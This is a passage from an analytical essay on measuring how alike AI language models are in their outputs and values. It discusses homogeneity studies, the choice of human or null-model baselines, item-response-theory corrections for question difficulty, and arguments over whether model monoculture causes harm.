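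Finally, shares of conversations or tokens don't reflect how consequential each use is. A request for a pancake recipe counts as much as a question about withdrawing a parent's life support, and a long coding session may outweigh both if tokens are counted. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks in Zou's survey but for only 7% of users overall. Weighting it by total tokens could give it a large influence on the score because of coding, where values seldom come up.

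Using separate shares for each topic removes much of this distortion, but an analyst who wants a single figure still has to choose how much weight to give each topic and defend that choice. One conversation about life support may matter more than a thousand about office etiquette, and usage data doesn't show how much more.

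## Choosing a baseline for too little diversity

A usage-weighted effective number of 1.25 doesn't by itself show that six models are too alike. If their users would score 1.2 on the same questions, the models are slightly more varied than the users. To judge the score, an analyst needs a baseline, which can be either human answers to the same questions or a null model of independent systems.

Much of the recent argument about baselines comes from a dispute over whether models write alike. That dispute is about text, but studies of values face the same problems.

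### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, such as one for a social media motto. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the responses into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

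The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, although one was trained by a Chinese company and the other by an American company. When asked to advertise iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

As a baseline, the researchers paired responses at random from the whole collection, and these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in September 2026 that this baseline makes any similarity look remarkable. Two responses to different requests share no topic or vocabulary, so any two writers on the same topic will look alike by comparison.

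They proposed a stricter comparison, using responses from 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They identified the ideas both by having a model label them and by grouping the embeddings.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
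| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, original study | not given | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8, which the re-examination treats as the original study's main threshold, therefore doesn't show that two responses express the same idea. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. But the pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so the shared request doesn't account for all of the similarity.

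The remaining gap is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another, because the 61% comes from the part of the original study that compared each model's responses with its own other responses, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of many models. The averages for different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is at about the level of the different-idea pairs. This comparison is rough because the models and requests were not identical.

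The two sides may disagree less about the baseline than the dispute suggests. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

Another of their measures has no baseline. For each request, they took the 50 most similar responses from a pool of 1,250 by 25 models and counted how many different models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model wrote in its own way, and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. Nobody has estimated the figure for 25 writers who are as varied as one would want.

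Even clear repetition is hard to interpret without data from people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% mentioned a river. Models may have collapsed onto one idea, or they may be reproducing a human habit, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

### Comparing models with people

Collecting new human answers is harder than it used to be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that AI had written most of the responses, so they didn't use them. Other researchers have used existing collections instead.

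*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from a set of conversations written by volunteers, which includes about three human answers to each prompt. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers by different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English.

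This baseline addresses the objection about different requests, because the people and the models answered the same prompts. But the models' responses were much longer, averaging 2,337 characters against 585 for the human answers, and two long, thorough replies are likely to share more content than two short ones. When Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters, each model's own responses were still much more alike than different people's answers, but they didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. They also used only one embedding method to measure the similarity between models.

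Basque was the one language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Models generally translate poorly into Basque, and in the study a model's responses were less varied in the languages it handled better. Models may therefore become more uniform in smaller languages as they improve, although the study only shows a correlation.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words, with prompts such as "Name a tree," so it didn't need to account for response length or use embeddings. Each model answered each of 96 prompts up to eight times. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the results with an earlier study that recorded the first example people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were oak, compared with 31% of people's.

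Those figures combine variation within models and between them, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in 14 of the categories. The leading answer took 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. People listed as many examples as they could while the models gave one word, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

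Together, the two studies are good evidence that models' responses to open-ended requests are more alike than people's. They are much weaker evidence about values, because choosing oak over ash expresses no moral or political view. One of Parikh's prompts comes closer by asking for a virtue, and its answers were among the most varied in the study, with the most common, honesty, making up only 23%. But naming a virtue doesn't show how a model would trade honesty against kindness, so a study of values needs to ask its own questions and collect human answers to them.

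### Whether models are becoming more alike

Another baseline is the model's own earlier releases. A steady fall in diversity from one release to the next would be a warning, even if nobody can agree on how much diversity is enough. The evidence on whether such a fall is happening is mixed.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. It tracked changes over time in 15 of the models, one open-weight release per year from each of five families from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those.

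| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | −10.0% |
| Match between individual sentences | +9.6% |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Response length | +31.5% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The count of 14 out of 21 gives how a model signs off as much weight as the content of its answer. Only the content measures are relevant to values, and their results conflict. Whole-response embeddings show the models converging, as they did in a 2026 study by Patel and colleagues that Qiu and colleagues cite, but the sentence-level comparison shows them diverging.

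Human ratings give some reason to trust the sentence-level result more. Eight annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning, and their ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence-level measure and 0.42 with the embeddings. But the models also came to differ more in length, and a long reply has more sentences with no close match in a short one. Some of the growth may therefore reflect length. The 15 models also varied in size, so the changes can't be attributed to newer training methods alone.

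Qiu and colleagues also offer a way to judge the distances on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_inter is the average distance between responses from different models, D_intra is the average distance between responses from the same model, and D_random is the distance between responses paired at random across prompts and models. An N of 1 means that switching models changes the response no more than asking the same model again. For embeddings, the three distances are 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895, which gives an N of 0.91.

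That makes the models look almost interchangeable, but it relies on the kind of random pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Measured directly, responses from different models were 74% further apart than responses from the same model. The ratio of D_inter to D_intra is safer for values because both distances come from answers to the same questions.

Parikh found that later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers, while several of the newest Claude models moved away from the consensus. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear trend across six major families. Recent models make up much of the comparison group, which could make them look more conventional, but giving three release periods equal weight hardly changed the ranking.

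None of these studies followed models' opinions over time. That would require asking each generation of models the same contested questions, with the same mix of developers and model sizes in each generation.

### How often independent models would agree

A null model needs no human answers, but it requires an assumption about why independent models would sometimes agree. Jo and colleagues use tests with right and wrong answers to show how much the results depend on that assumption.

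Suppose two independent models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, the models should agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, 58% of the time. If instead half the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, they should agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for monoculture.

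Jo and colleagues account for difficulty with item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams:

P(model j answers item i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. After fitting this formula, the researchers checked whether the models' successes and failures were correlated beyond what it predicted.

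The analysis used results from 72 models on one set of about 14,000 questions and 451 models on a harder set of about 12,000. The models appeared strongly correlated when the null model ignored question difficulty. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the correlation, and some correlations became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates came from the models themselves. If the models are similar, the formula counts their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions are hard, which can understate their similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation between them fell to the level of noise. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which correctly answered some of the questions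 that OpenAI's models had missed.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement, even among identical models, so making it more detailed doesn't solve the problem. They advise analysts to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which causes of agreement the null model may explain away, and then to try several reasonable versions. If the results conflict, the analyst should look for the reason. In the set of 451 models, for example, the remaining similarities followed developers and model families more than skill in particular subjects, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture. For the set of 72, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the test to work.

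The same choices of null model and population affect other studies, including Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), which covers 50 models.

Value questions have no correct answers, so they have no difficulty in this sense. The nearest equivalent is probably how much people agree on each question, though this is an inference from Jo and colleagues' work, which did not test it. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to torture animals for fun, so agreement between two models on that question is no more suspicious than agreement on the answer to an easy sum.

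An analyst could therefore treat each model as a person drawn at random from some population. If h(k) is the share of people who choose answer k, the expected agreement between two models on a question is

Expected agreement = Σ h(k)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose that half the questions in a survey are close to settled and half divide people evenly. The last column gives invented results for a group of models.

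| Type of question | People who say yes | Two random people agree | Two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly settled | 95% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Contested | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 72.5% | 70% | 80% |

If the models say yes to all the settled questions and half of the contested ones, their overall rate is 75%. A null model based only on this rate would predict 62.5% agreement, so the observed 80% would look 17.5 points too high. Allowing for how people answer each question reduces the excess to 10 points. The contested questions matter most, because on the settled ones the models remove only a small amount of human dissent.

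This approach combines the two baselines. Its estimates for each question come from people, so the baseline doesn't hide similarity among the models. However, the analyst has to choose which people to use.

### Which people to compare with

Suppose 90% of people in one country and 10% in another think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Two people drawn at random from the same country agree 82% of the time. If the countries are the same size, two people drawn at random from the combined population agree only 50% of the time. A group of models that agree 75% of the time is more varied than either country but less varied than the two together. Anyone who claims that models are too uniform therefore has to say which population they are being compared with.

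One of Parikh's results would probably reverse with a different population. When people named a country, 66% chose the United States, because the participants were American undergraduates in about 2004. The models looked more varied than people because they named Japan, France, Canada and others, and their most common answer made up only 31% of the total. No country has a fifth of the world's population, so if people in a worldwide sample each named their own country, their answers would be more varied than the models'.

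The right baseline population depends on the concern behind the measurement. If the concern is AI's effect on a national election, the right population is that country's voters. A world sample is more suitable for a model sold everywhere with the same defaults, although a high score against it wouldn't show that minorities in any particular country can find their views in the model's answers. The model's users are a natural choice for an exposure-weighted score, but they may not represent people who don't use the model but are affected by its advice.

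Experts are a better baseline when a question depends mainly on evidence. For example, a study of treatment decisions might compare models with physicians. Experts' authority is narrower on questions that combine evidence with values. Economists can say how rent control affects the supply of housing, but they have no special standing to decide how much a tenant's security is worth.

The baseline should also specify when the public was surveyed. If millions of people take advice from the same few assistants, their opinions may converge. Models compared with a 2030 survey of the public could then appear to have become more diverse without having changed. An older survey avoids this problem but misses changes in opinion that have nothing to do with AI. Comparing the models with both a fixed survey and a recent one would show how much the choice of survey matters.

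### Whether more diversity is better

Matching human variation isn't always a sensible goal. If 5% of respondents say that a man may hit his wife, a group of 20 models that matched them perfectly would include one that agreed. Few people would count that model's absence as a loss. There is also good reason for every model to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

A human population can itself be too uniform, and matching models to its opinions preserves any consensus, even a mistaken one. For example, models that matched public opinion in 1850 would mostly have opposed votes for women, and the reformers' case would have been hard to find.

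One response is to sort the questions before seeing the models' answers. The analyst can set aside the questions that evidence or a basic moral minimum should settle, and apply the human baseline only to the rest. The sorting involves value judgements, but if the analyst publishes the list, critics can move a question from one group to the other and recalculate.

Hedden and Raghavan, who mainly discuss hiring, raise a broader doubt about whether monoculture does much harm. Critics such as the philosopher Kathleen Creel argue that if every employer uses the same algorithm, people it ranks poorly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of algorithms doesn't change the number of jobs, so it doesn't change the number of people without a job either. An applicant who comes second at one firm can be first in line at the next, even if both use the same ranking.

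They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one after the other. If we know nothing about the algorithms, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of not being hired, whether the firms share a ranking or use different ones. A shared algorithm may even have an advantage, because discrimination is easier to trace to one ranking than to the interaction of many.

Creel holds that people whom a shared system excludes could reasonably reject it if an alternative with little downside, such as some randomness in screening, would let a human consider more of them. Her argument therefore doesn't depend only on the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the first screening is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

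Their central argument is much weaker when applied to values, because opinions aren't scarce the way jobs are. A model that gives advice in keeping with Catholic teaching takes nothing from secular users. Suppose a population has ten equal groups with different outlooks, and each of ten models serves nine of them well. If every model serves the same group badly, a tenth of the population has no suitable model, but if each serves a different group badly, everyone has nine. Diversity here reduces the number of people left out, which it can't do when the number of jobs is fixed.

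Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and are more likely than one to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. But a single system could combine all the algorithms and do at least as well, although it isn't clear that anyone could build one in practice. The equivalent for values would be a single model that everyone used and that set out every reasonable position.

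One developer would still decide which positions such a model treats as reasonable and how it describes them. An omission, or a change made under government pressure, would reach every user at once. With several independent developers, people could notice either by comparing their models' answers.

Diversity between models protects users from omissions only if they compare the models' answers. If three models each omit an important consideration 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three omit it in only 0.8% of cases, so a user who consults all three will almost always see it. A user who consults only one will still miss it 20% of the time, and more diversity between models makes the advice that user gets depend more on which model they happened to choose.
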